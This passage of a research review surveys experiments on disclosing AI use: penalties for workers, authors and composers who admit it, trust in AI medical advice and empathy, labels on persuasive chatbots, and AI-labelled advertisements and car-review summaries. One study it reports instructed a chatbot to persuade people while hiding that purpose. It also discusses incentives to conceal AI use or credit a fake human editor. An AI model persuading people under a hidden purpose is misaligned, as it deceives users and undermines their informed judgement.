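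In the next experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. The managers knew their own pay would depend on how well the chosen candidate had performed, so they had a financial reason to judge accurately. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user. Admitting AI use may therefore help or hurt a job applicant, depending on how often the hiring manager uses it.

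In the last experiment, 1,006 people rated candidates for manual work, such as taking notes by hand, or digital work, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to think AI users were lazy and therefore less suited to the job, especially for manual work. The penalty disappeared for digital work that clearly suited AI, where AI users seemed slightly better suited than other candidates.

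All these judgements were first impressions of strangers. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for someone whose colleagues already know them to be hardworking.

### Famous composers and silent employees

A strong reputation did not protect people from the penalty in two experiments by Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent, published in *Academy of Management Discoveries* in 2026. Carnevale (2026) describes the experiments in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*. In the first, everyone heard the same short piece of video game music. The researchers attributed it either to the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer or to a first-year music student, and told some listeners that the composer had collaborated with AI.

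Disclosing AI use damaged the reputations of both Zimmer and the student composer, even though listeners assumed that Zimmer had relied on AI less. Zimmer may be an unusual test case, because he has said he would not use AI to compose, according to FIU's *AI may boost productivity* (2026). Listeners who knew this might have reacted to an apparent change of principle.

The second experiment used four descriptions of an advertising employee known for creative work. In the first, the employee openly used AI for creative tasks, and in the second, only for administrative tasks such as scheduling meetings. In the third, the employee avoided AI on the grounds that creativity should come from a person's own thoughts and experiences. The fourth did not mention AI. Admitting to creative use harmed the employee's reputation, and limiting AI to administrative work reduced the harm only slightly. The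 employee's reputation was no better when the description said they avoided AI than when it did not mention AI.

Unravelling depends on people assuming the worst about anyone who doesn't say whether they used AI, and these participants apparently did not. They had just read about the employee's creativity and had little reason to suspect AI, so silence might look worse in a workplace where hidden AI use is common. The denial also came with a statement of principle, which some people may have found self-righteous.

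### Readers who learn about AI after judging the author

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* had 261 people in Japan rate an author before and after disclosure. They read texts such as apology letters, diary entries, news reports and poems. Between the two ratings, the researchers told them that AI had generated or edited anywhere from none to all of the text, and highlighted the sentences concerned. In fact, an AI model had written every text, with minor human corrections.

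Readers' opinions of the author fell further when the researchers disclosed more AI involvement. On a seven-point scale, trust in the author fell about a third of a point more per question for personal messages, such as thank-you letters, than for factual descriptions, and likeability fell about half a point more. Perceived competence, however, fell less for personal messages. Readers seem to have objected mainly to what AI use implied about the author's sincerity. One said that even a little AI in an apology made it hard to believe.

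The readers' explanations also show that disclosure can change how people see a text they have already read. In 132 of 929 written comments, readers complained of mechanical or unnatural writing, although the wording had not changed since they first rated the author. In another 103, they mentioned a lack of effort or independence, mostly when the disclosed share of AI was at least half. The most common response, with 183 comments, was that the author had used AI appropriately, usually when the disclosed share was below half.

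Many readers thought more highly of the author when they learned that AI had written none of the text, unlike the participants who read the advertising employee's denial. One reason may be that these readers heard it from the researchers, whom they had less reason to doubt than an author with a reputation to protect.

### The Replicant Effect

An older experiment suggests that the penalty depends on what other people are doing. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), people rated the trustworthiness of ten Airbnb hosts based on their profiles. One group believed that the hosts had written their own profiles, while the other watched a short video of a supposed AI system that wrote profiles for hosts. In reality, people had written all ten profiles.

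The 389 participants kept for analysis gave the hosts the same average trust rating in both groups, 66.64 out of 100. In two further experiments, the researchers told participants that AI had written only some of the profiles. Participants then distrusted hosts whose profiles had an AI label or seemed AI-written to them. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

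One explanation is that AI use is informative only when hosts can choose it. When some hosts write their own profiles, guests may infer that the others care less, but they can't infer anything about an individual host from AI use if the website uses it to write every profile. The equal averages don't prove that people are indifferent when everyone uses AI, though. Participants may have rated the ten hosts relative to one another, which would hide a dislike that applied equally to all of them.

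Participants also tended to suspect the same profiles, apparently because they shared ideas about how AI writes. Humans had written all the profiles, so some hosts lost trust only because their style matched those ideas.

Uncertainty about AI use did not lower payoffs in the economic games. An index of players' payoffs averaged 0.71 when they did not know whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, 0.69 when they knew it was a human, and 0.65 when they knew it was an AI.

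### Prejudice or a reasonable inference?

Judging someone less favorably for using AI can be reasonable even when the work is good. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) point out in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, an early presentation of their research, that AI reduces the effort and ability needed to get a result, so others can infer less about the person from it.

Suppose half of a group of engineers are skilled. Without AI, 80% of the skilled engineers and 20% of the others write good code (the figures are invented). An engineer who writes good code then has an 80% chance of being skilled. If AI raises those success rates to 90% and 70%, the chance falls to about 56%. A manager who thinks less of the engineer after learning about the AI is being reasonable, even though the code is just as good.

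This reasoning could explain some of the results in *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), for which 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code. Reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average. But the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The code and the stated use of AI were the same, so the extra penalty must come from assumptions about women and older people. Reif and colleagues found no such difference by age or gender, but their participants read brief descriptions of employees and did not review any work.

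People may also reasonably infer from someone's use of AI how much that person cares. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett in which people criticised using AI for social tasks much more than for practical ones such as coding or scheduling. The effort put into a personal letter is part of its message, but few people care how much effort went into a timetable.

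Some of the other results are harder to justify as inferences about skill or effort. Proofreading with AI is weak evidence of a writer's ability, and scheduling meetings with it is even weaker evidence of an advertiser's creativity, yet observers penalized people for admitting either. Zimmer's skill was already well established too. Observers may simply disapprove of AI use as a breach of the norms of a job, as Schilke and Reimann propose. Some people in the trust experiments were inconsistent, condemning others for using AI even when they used it themselves.

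The penalty should shrink as AI use becomes common, whether it comes from a norm or from inference. In the case of inference, *Inspired or entitled?* argues that observers learn less from knowing who uses AI once most people do. The evidence on people who already use AI is mixed. In experiments by Reif and colleagues, frequent users were less likely to think other users lazy, and the Japanese readers who rated their own AI skills highly were more tolerant of authors who used it. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell just as much among people who used AI often. It fell less among those who liked technology or thought AI accurate, so the penalty may depend more on what people think of AI than on how often they use it.

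## Experiments on advice, empathy and persuasion from a known AI

An AI can also advise, comfort or persuade people directly, with no human author to judge. Whether people penalise the AI depends on what they want from it. They trust the same medical advice somewhat less, and find the same words of support less comforting, when they believe these came from an AI. But an argument about public policy changes their minds about as much whether or not they know an AI wrote it.

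### Medical advice

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 American adults three short conversations in which someone asks for health advice. The questions were whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze one's eggs to have children later. The researchers told each participant that the advice came from a registered nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. The averages below are for the cholesterol and chest-discomfort conversations.

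| Stated source | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Should the patient follow it? (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |

Replacing the human nurse with the AI nurse lowered credibility ratings by 10% of the scale, but lowered agreement that the patient should follow the advice by only about 5%. The AI nurse did no better than ChatGPT, so describing an AI as a medical specialist did not help.

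The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Half the participants read advice that fit common expectations, such as going straight to hospital with chest discomfort. The other half read accurate but unexpected advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. Participants rated the unexpected advice 0.34 points lower on credibility and 0.28 points lower on whether to follow it, with similar drops for all three sources.

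The nurse's licence may explain part of the gap between the nurse and the AIs. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, people gave more weight to an algorithm than to the guesses of ordinary people. Landrum and colleagues had no group that saw the advice without a source, so some of the gap could be a bonus for the nurse rather than a penalty for the AIs. They also removed anyone who couldn't say where the advice came from, so the penalty is probably smaller among real patients.

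The gap was narrower among people who distrust medicine. Participants who agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do" tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13). Their ratings of ChatGPT showed no such pattern, which is hard to explain if they simply prefer machines to medical institutions. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

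*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two earlier experiments in which 2,280 people read the same answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI chatbot or both. The answers dealt with giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. In the first experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations and ratings of empathy by 0.27, but people found the answers just as easy to understand. The joint label lowered reliability by 0.29, so adding a doctor didn't help. In the second, with 1,230 British adults, both AI labels also reduced people's stated willingness to follow the advice, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

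Participants in the second experiment could also save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The link was saved by 19.3% of participants when the answers were attributed to a doctor, 18.5% when they were attributed to an AI, and 22.9% when they were attributed to both. These differences were not statistically significant. But with 410 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI and the doctor was about −6 to +5 percentage points, so the AI label could have put off almost a third of the people who would otherwise have saved the link. Participants may also have saved it more out of curiosity about a new tool than willingness to act on its advice.

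Other evidence on willingness to use AI advice is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people thought a source less competent once they knew it was an AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use or share it. In another experiment, people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know which source the advice came from.

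Doctors who use AI are penalised too. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician. Their willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when the description did not mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. The differences between the three uses were not significant, so doctors may lose patients by disclosing even that AI helps with their paperwork. However, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* notes that in some similar experiments, people accepted a doctor assisted by AI as readily as a doctor alone. It also describes one proposed reason for the penalty, that patients think an algorithm is less able to consider their individual circumstances.

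AI labels lower belief in news headlines as well. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and feel less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but Altay and Gilardi think participants assumed AI had done all the work. A label can therefore make people less willing to believe true headlines, as it can with sound medical advice.

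### Emotional support

*AI can help people feel heard* (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who the recipient thought had written it by varying both. This meant telling some people the opposite of the truth (Labroots, 2024). AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

The quality effect was therefore positive, and the disclosure penalty roughly cancelled it out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that AI and human replies made people feel equally heard when the labels were truthful. A support service that replaced human staff with AI would score about the same on this measure if it disclosed the change, and higher if it concealed it.

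The same article reports experiments with 556 people in which AI replies seemed more compassionate than human ones, even when readers knew the source. Those readers were judging replies to other people's troubles, and someone who is in distress may care more whether a person is listening.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) isolated the disclosure penalty by using only AI replies. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a human had written them. In the first study, as described by Zhao (2025) in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, 725 participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly composed a reply.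 Everyone received an AI reply to what they had written, and those who thought it came from a human rated its empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher.

Zhao repeated the study with a different AI model and found a gap of 0.47 standard deviations among 272 people. The sample is small enough that this estimate is compatible with the original study's.

The penalty also depended on the kind of empathy in the reply. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference when the researchers prompted the AI to show that it understood the person's feelings, but the human label raised ratings when the reply emphasised sharing those feelings or caring about the person. People may accept that an AI can work out what they are feeling but doubt that it feels anything itself.

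Many participants also chose to wait for a human reply when they could have had an AI's at once. Some waited only for a human to read what they had written, without getting a reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes the same conflict between people's ratings and their choices. One explanation, given in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, is that people value empathy partly because a friend who listens gives up time and energy, which a chatbot doesn't. The choice to wait for a reader who won't reply supports this explanation better than the ratings do, because it can't depend on the quality of a reply. If people want a person's attention, better wording won't remove the penalty, and a service that hides its use of AI deprives them of that attention.

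Concealing AI use may not preserve the full value of a reply either. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected AI help with a supposedly human reply thought it less empathic. But people formed these suspicions themselves, so they may have suspected AI because the reply seemed hollow. Zhao found no significant link in the smaller sample.

### Policy arguments

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label weakens an argument. The researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy on one of four topics: geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the legal liability of social media platforms. They chose topics on which few people have firm opinions, so that the messages would have a good chance of working. Everyone assigned to a topic read the same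 message, which the researchers attributed to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. The change in support differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, and was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

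AI labels did lower the perceived accuracy of headlines, perhaps because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source. An argument gives them reasons they can weigh. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their messages remained persuasive despite the label because they relied on facts and logic. This would also explain why labels affect pictures, which serve as evidence only if they are real. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief in the claims implied by AI images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The word "expert" in Gallegos and colleagues' label may instead have offset any dislike of AI.

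Some earlier results seem to contradict the finding on policy arguments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI, especially compared with a human expert. But people's opinion of an argument doesn't always predict whether it changes their minds, so both results may be correct.

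A study by Ballot and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the other findings. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with an AI, and their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. People who believe a conspiracy theory have firmer views than people who have never thought about drug imports, and may look harder for a reason to dismiss anyone who disagrees. However, Gallegos and colleagues cite a similar study in which the label made no significant difference.

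*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people and found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on attitudes or behaviour. AI had less influence on people's stated intentions, so experiments that measure only intentions may exaggerate what a speaker loses by disclosing AI use.

### Disclosing a chatbot's purpose

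Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested intent disclosure (telling people what an AI is trying to achieve) in a preregistered experiment with 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each participant exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

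The experiment had three randomly assigned groups. The control group saw an ordinary chat window. The second group saw a card stating that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and that all its messages were AI-generated. The card used the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, and a banner repeated the notice throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The warning named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and disclosed that the chatbot would hide its purpose. Participants who saw a card had to spend at least ten seconds on it. The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no information about which group a person was in.

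| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Used an explicit phrase of disagreement | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Support for penalising the campaign (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

The last two rows are adjusted for people's initial opinion of the policy. With the same kind of adjustment, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, while adding the intent disclosure reduced it by 6.83 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The reduction appeared on all 60 issues, although the statistical method pulls each issue's estimate towards the average. About a fifth of the third group could not correctly recall the intent disclosure. For people who took it in, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate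 a reduction of about 8.6 points.

People who knew the chatbot's purpose argued back more, in their heads and in the chat. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt less warmly towards the chatbot, but were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group, 3.4 compared with 3.0.

People also thought less of the campaign when they were told the chatbot's intent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked them whether the campaign's approach was acceptable, and whether an organisation that used it was untrustworthy, harmed its own cause and should be held publicly accountable. The intent disclosure worsened the scores for both the approach and the organisation by about a third of a point, while the AI label alone had no significant effect on either. People who knew the chatbot's purpose still rated the approach above the midpoint of 4 on average.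 They may have objected partly to the instruction to hide that purpose, which an honest campaign would not have given. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning about that instruction from the effect of learning the goal.

Participants were also taking a paid survey and had to complete two rounds of chat. In a real campaign, some people would leave as soon as they read such a warning, so the loss to the campaign could be greater.

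### What the null results rule out

The confidence intervals from the two persuasion experiments indicate how much influence an AI label could be removing undetected.

| Comparison | Estimated effect of the AI label | 95% confidence interval | Largest loss, as a share of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written message, compared with no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to 1.96 | about 18% |
| Written message, compared with a human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to 0.80 | about 30% |
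| Chatbot, compared with no label | +0.06 points | −2.35 to 2.47 | about 19% |

Both experiments make it very unlikely that adding an AI label to unlabelled material removes a quarter or more of its persuasive effect, but a loss of up to about a fifth remains possible. The loss could be larger when the AI label is compared with a human label, particularly among people who believed the label they saw, for whom the estimate was −1.82 points and the interval extended to −3.74. Older participants also responded 3.13 points less to the AI label than to the human one, though this was one of several subgroup comparisons.

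Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant difference, and they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect lies inside limits chosen in advance. Their limits were 3.7 points in either direction, and the label's effect fell well within them. On their scale, the largest loss in the table is about 0.09 standard deviations, much less than the average penalty of 0.24 that Raj and colleagues found for creative writing. The intent disclosure's effect was 0.25 standard deviations, about the same as the creative-writing penalty, yet it halved the chatbot's persuasiveness.

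The chatbot's label mostly served as a reminder, because 98% of the control group already knew they were talking to an AI. The label might have mattered more if the chatbot had passed for a human, but this experiment didn't test that. The written messages are a better test of knowing the source, because the AI label raised the share of people who believed an AI was the author by about 64 percentage points. If the label affects people only through this belief, the largest loss in the table, 1.73 points, becomes about 2.7 points for each person whose belief it changed, or 28% of the average persuasive effect.

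These limits also apply only to the kinds of argument tested, since both experiments used factual messages on issues where people were open to persuasion. A label might do more to reduce the persuasiveness of a personal story, or of a message on an issue where people already have strong views.

Where a label has so little effect, it gives listeners little protection. A campaign that labels its chatbot keeps most or all of its influence, and people judge its methods no more harshly. The campaign may still gain influence by replacing human staff with the chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Both advantages exceed the largest loss from labelling that is consistent with the British experiment's results,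 although the two studies used different issues and models.

Knowing that the speaker is an AI also does not help listeners judge whether its claims are true. In conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Time may protect people more than a label does, since the AI's average persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured attitudes only right after the chat, so the benefit of disclosing intent may also shrink as the persuasion wears off.

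Disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade protects users better at first, but it gives campaigns a much stronger reason to conceal that intent. A campaign that complied would lose about half of its immediate influence and some goodwill. It could avoid much of that loss by describing a persuasive chatbot as an information service, and users would have no easy way to check. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

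## Experiments on labelled advertisements and products

Online sellers can measure a disclosure penalty in clicks and purchases instead of relying on what people say they would do. In field experiments, an AI label reduced car purchases and clicks on beauty advertisements, but increased clicks on a Chinese shampoo brand's posts.

### Beauty advertisements on Google

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose tested advertisements designed by human experts, human designs altered by AI, and images generated from scratch by AI. Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) reports that the fully AI-generated advertisements raised the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, by up to 19%. The altered designs did no better than the human ones, and disclosing AI involvement reduced effectiveness by up to 31.5%.

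The clicks came from campaigns for beauty brands on the Google Display Network, which places banners on websites and in apps. People saw the banners 105,999 times and clicked 4,026 times, according to *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, an article by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising software. The label on some of the AI banners read "AI-generated" or "AI-edited", according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

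Both percentages use the unlabelled human-made banners as their baseline, so the 31.5% is a net effect, like the 15% gap in the greeting-card example, and not the disclosure penalty.

| Comparison | Click-through rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled AI banners and human banners (quality effect) | 4.44% and 3.73% | +19% |
| Labelled AI banners and human banners (net effect) | 2.56% and 3.73% | −31% |
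| Labelled and unlabelled AI banners (disclosure penalty) | 2.56% and 4.44% | −42% |

The −42% would be exact only if all the labelled banners were fully AI-generated. The 2.56% seems to include AI-altered banners, which did about as well as human-made ones when unlabelled. The penalty probably lies between 31% and 42%, depending on the mix of AI-generated and AI-altered banners. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* presents the 31.5% simply as the effect of telling consumers about the AI, and PPC Land reports that the IAB, an advertising trade body, uses that figure to argue against blanket labelling.

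The researchers also showed people identical images in a laboratory, and those who knew that AI had made the images rated them lower. This supports a real penalty, but the field figures are less certain than they look. Google's software helps decide who sees each banner, so the versions may have reached different kinds of people. Some AI banners also showed packaging that the AI had redesigned. This raised clicks further, perhaps because the bottle looked better. The field results cover one type of product and measure only clicks, so they don't show how much the label reduced sales.

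The label was also more prominent than many real ones. Google now puts its AI disclosure in a panel that viewers open through a menu on the advertisement, and may also label the advertisement itself, depending on local rules. Few people are likely to open the panel, so a disclosure there should hurt advertisers much less than a label on the banner.

### AI images that pass as human-made

Viewers may penalise an unlabelled AI-generated advertisement if they recognise it as AI-generated. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI in disguise*, using data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. In July 2023, Taboola gave its advertisers a free tool for generating images. It did not tell viewers which images came from the tool.

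The data covered more than 16 billion views of 305,121 advertisements. Advertisers chose when to use the tool, so a simple comparison of AI and human images would be misleading. Exner and colleagues therefore compared only AI and human versions that the same advertiser had started on the same day, in the same campaign and with the same landing page. This left 4,633 advertisements with about 370 million views.

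People clicked on 0.76% of the AI advertisements they saw and 0.65% of the human-made ones. The AI advantage disappeared when the researchers compared versions within the same campaign. Their main estimate was that AI images got 7% fewer clicks (95% confidence interval from 19% fewer to 6% more).

The researchers then asked five online raters to judge whether each image was human-made or AI-generated. They converted the answers into a score from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-generated). AI images averaged 0.49 and human images 0.38, so the raters could barely distinguish them. The raters judged about a quarter of the human images to be probably or definitely AI-generated.

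An AI image's performance depended on this score. The researchers' model compares it with a human-made image that looks equally artificial:

change in the log-odds of a click = 0.287 − 0.518 × score

Because clicks are rare, the odds of a click are almost the same as the click-through rate. An AI image with a score of 0 would get about 33% more clicks than its human counterpart (95% confidence interval 10% to 62%). The advantage disappears at a score of about 0.55, and an image with a score of 1 would get about 21% fewer clicks. The average AI image scores close to 0.55, which explains why AI images did neither better nor worse overall.

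Given these results, advertisers have an incentive to conceal AI use even where nobody uses labels. An advertiser who generates ten images and picks the one that looks most like a photograph can expect more clicks. Another who tests all ten and keeps the most successful will tend to make the same choice without meaning to deceive anyone. If suspicion of AI puts viewers off, a label would harm these convincing images most, because viewers already suspect the others.

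However, the study doesn't prove that suspicion causes the loss of clicks. An image with garbled lettering or garish colours looks artificial and is also a worse advertisement. Exner and colleagues controlled for visual features including colour, sharpness and the presence of text, and the penalty for looking artificial remained. But raters may be responding to flaws that these measures miss.

The extra clicks did not seem to come from people with less interest in buying. Among advertisements meant to produce purchases, the share of clicks that led to a purchase was 18% higher for AI images, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share also did not depend reliably on how artificial the image looked.

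Raters tended to associate large faces and attractive composition with human work, although the AI images scored higher for attractiveness and were, if anything, more likely to contain a large face. They correctly associated strong colours with AI. Taboola's tool used Stable Diffusion 2, an early image generator. People find newer models' images harder to recognise as AI-made, so more AI advertisements may now fall in the profitable range. Advertisers can also vet AI images. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company in which AI images that marketers had vetted outperformed human designs.

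Suspicion of AI use can also harm advertisers who didn't use AI. PPC Land cites a Raptive survey of 3,000 American adults in which people who suspected that AI had written an article were 14% less inclined to consider buying products advertised beside it.

### Review summaries on a car-sales site

A label might matter more or less for an expensive purchase than for a click on an advertisement. Choi, Ghose and colleagues tested this on a large car-sales platform in Asia in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, and presented the results at a US Federal Trade Commission conference. The experiment ran from November 2024 to August 2025 with 152,634 users, and the cars cost about $62,000 on average.

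The researchers randomly assigned users to seven groups. One group saw no summary of customer reviews. The other six saw either a balanced summary, which listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, or one that listed only strengths. Each type appeared with no label, with the label "Human Editor-Generated" or with the label "AI-Generated". The researchers recorded whether users requested a dealer appointment and whether they bought the car.

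The table compares five of these conditions with the unlabelled balanced summary. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

| Summary | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, human label | −0.019 | +0.085 |
| Balanced, AI label | +0.089* | −0.204* |
| Positive-only, no label | +0.041* | +0.040 |
| Positive-only, human label | +0.031 | +0.129* |
| Positive-only, AI label | −0.007 | +0.057 |

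These numbers are probit coefficients, not percentages. A probit model gives each user a score and converts it into a probability:

probability = Φ(baseline score + coefficient)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the score, so a coefficient's effect on the probability depends on how common the outcome already is. On average, 2.6% of visits to a car's page led to an appointment, a score of −1.94. Adding 0.089 raises the probability to about 3.2%, an increase of nearly a quarter. About 0.1% of visits led to a purchase, a score of −3.09. The AI label on a balanced summary lowered that score by 0.204, which roughly halved the probability of a purchase to about 0.05%.

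At these rates, the label would lead to about 590 more appointments and 50 fewer sales per 100,000 visits. Dealers would need about 65 appointments to sell a car, up from 26, so they would also spend more time on each sale.

The size of the fall in purchases is uncertain because so few people bought a car. There were 547 purchases across the seven conditions, with between 38 and 110 in each. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label's effect runs from a loss of about a quarter of purchases to about two-thirds.

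Choi and colleagues attribute both effects to credibility. They propose that users expect an AI to have read many reviews, so the label makes a car's strengths and weaknesses more believable. The strengths give users a reason to visit a dealer, but the weaknesses weigh more heavily when someone has to commit $62,000. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which supports this explanation because users had more reason to think that the AI had found a general pattern in those cases.

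If this explanation is right, the label reduced sales because people trusted the AI, which is closer to algorithm appreciation than to algorithm aversion. Some users may have benefited from taking accurate warnings seriously and avoiding a car that didn't suit them. Either way, the seller has a reason to remove the label.

The presentation states that an AI label on a positive-only summary reduces appointments and boosts purchases, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Neither coefficient for the labelled positive-only summary is distinguishable from zero, and both compare it with a balanced summary rather than with an unlabelled positive-only one. Compared with the unlabelled positive-only summary, the appointment score was 0.048 lower with the label (standard error about 0.02) and the purchase score was 0.017 higher (standard error about 0.05). The fall in appointments may be real,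 but there is no good evidence that purchases rose.

Purchases did not clearly fall, which fits the credibility explanation, because a summary containing only positive points has no weaknesses for the label to reinforce. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall.

A positive-only summary with a human label was the only version that significantly increased purchases. At average rates, it would lead to about three times as many car sales as a balanced summary with an AI label. A platform that uses AI to write its summaries could therefore gain the most by leaving out the weaknesses and crediting a human editor, which would mislead buyers about both the cars and who wrote the summaries.

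### Shampoo posts on Weibo

He, Huang and Meng found in *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?* that disclosure helped. They collected advertising texts for a new shampoo brand from the company's employees, from employees working with ChatGPT, and from ChatGPT alone. In June and July 2023, they paid to show 435 posts with these texts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Each post reached about 48,000 people. Some posts opened with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had written the text, alone or with a human.

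Without disclosure, about 0.25% of viewers responded to each of the three kinds of text. Disclosure increased responses to the same text by 48.1% when ChatGPT had written it alone and by 30.6% when a human had helped.

Most of this increase came from people clicking to expand a post, and likes did not rise significantly. He and colleagues think the mention of ChatGPT made people curious, which is plausible because ChatGPT was only a few months old. Readers may also have clicked to see text that the disclosure at the top had pushed out of view, since Weibo shows only five lines of a post until the reader clicks.

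The result is also based on only 82 disclosed posts, because Weibo banned labels for ChatGPT's writing a few days into the experiment. Each post had many viewers, but the estimate depends on a limited set of texts for one product.

Curiosity is less likely to explain the results of the researchers' survey, in which 1,055 people read the full texts and were paid to rate them. Disclosure raised the average score by 2.96% for ChatGPT's texts, 5.26% for joint work and 4.17% for human work. Each person saw all three kinds side by side, and any label seems to have raised scores. The ChatGPT label raised them slightly less than the human label, but the difference was not significant. The survey therefore shows no sign of a disclosure penalty and little sign of a special preference for AI.

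These results don't directly contradict the fall in clicks on beauty banners. Weibo users could click out of curiosity about ChatGPT without intending to buy anything, while a click on a banner usually takes the viewer away from the page they are reading. He and colleagues expect interest in ChatGPT to fade, so the same label might attract fewer clicks today.

### Tests by the advertising industry

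Companies that make, test or sell advertising have run their own experiments and tend to find that labels do no harm. In an experiment reported by Marketing Dive, the advertising research company MediaScience tested labels on video advertisements with 900 Americans. It worked with the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a university research centre, and with its own AI video platform, MediaPet, so it has a commercial interest in reassuring advertisers.

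| Label | Realised AI made the advertisement | Liked the advertisement | Positive about the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 63% | 51% |
| Text in the first three seconds | 46% | 70% | 51% |
| Text in seconds four to six | 40% | 70% | 49% |
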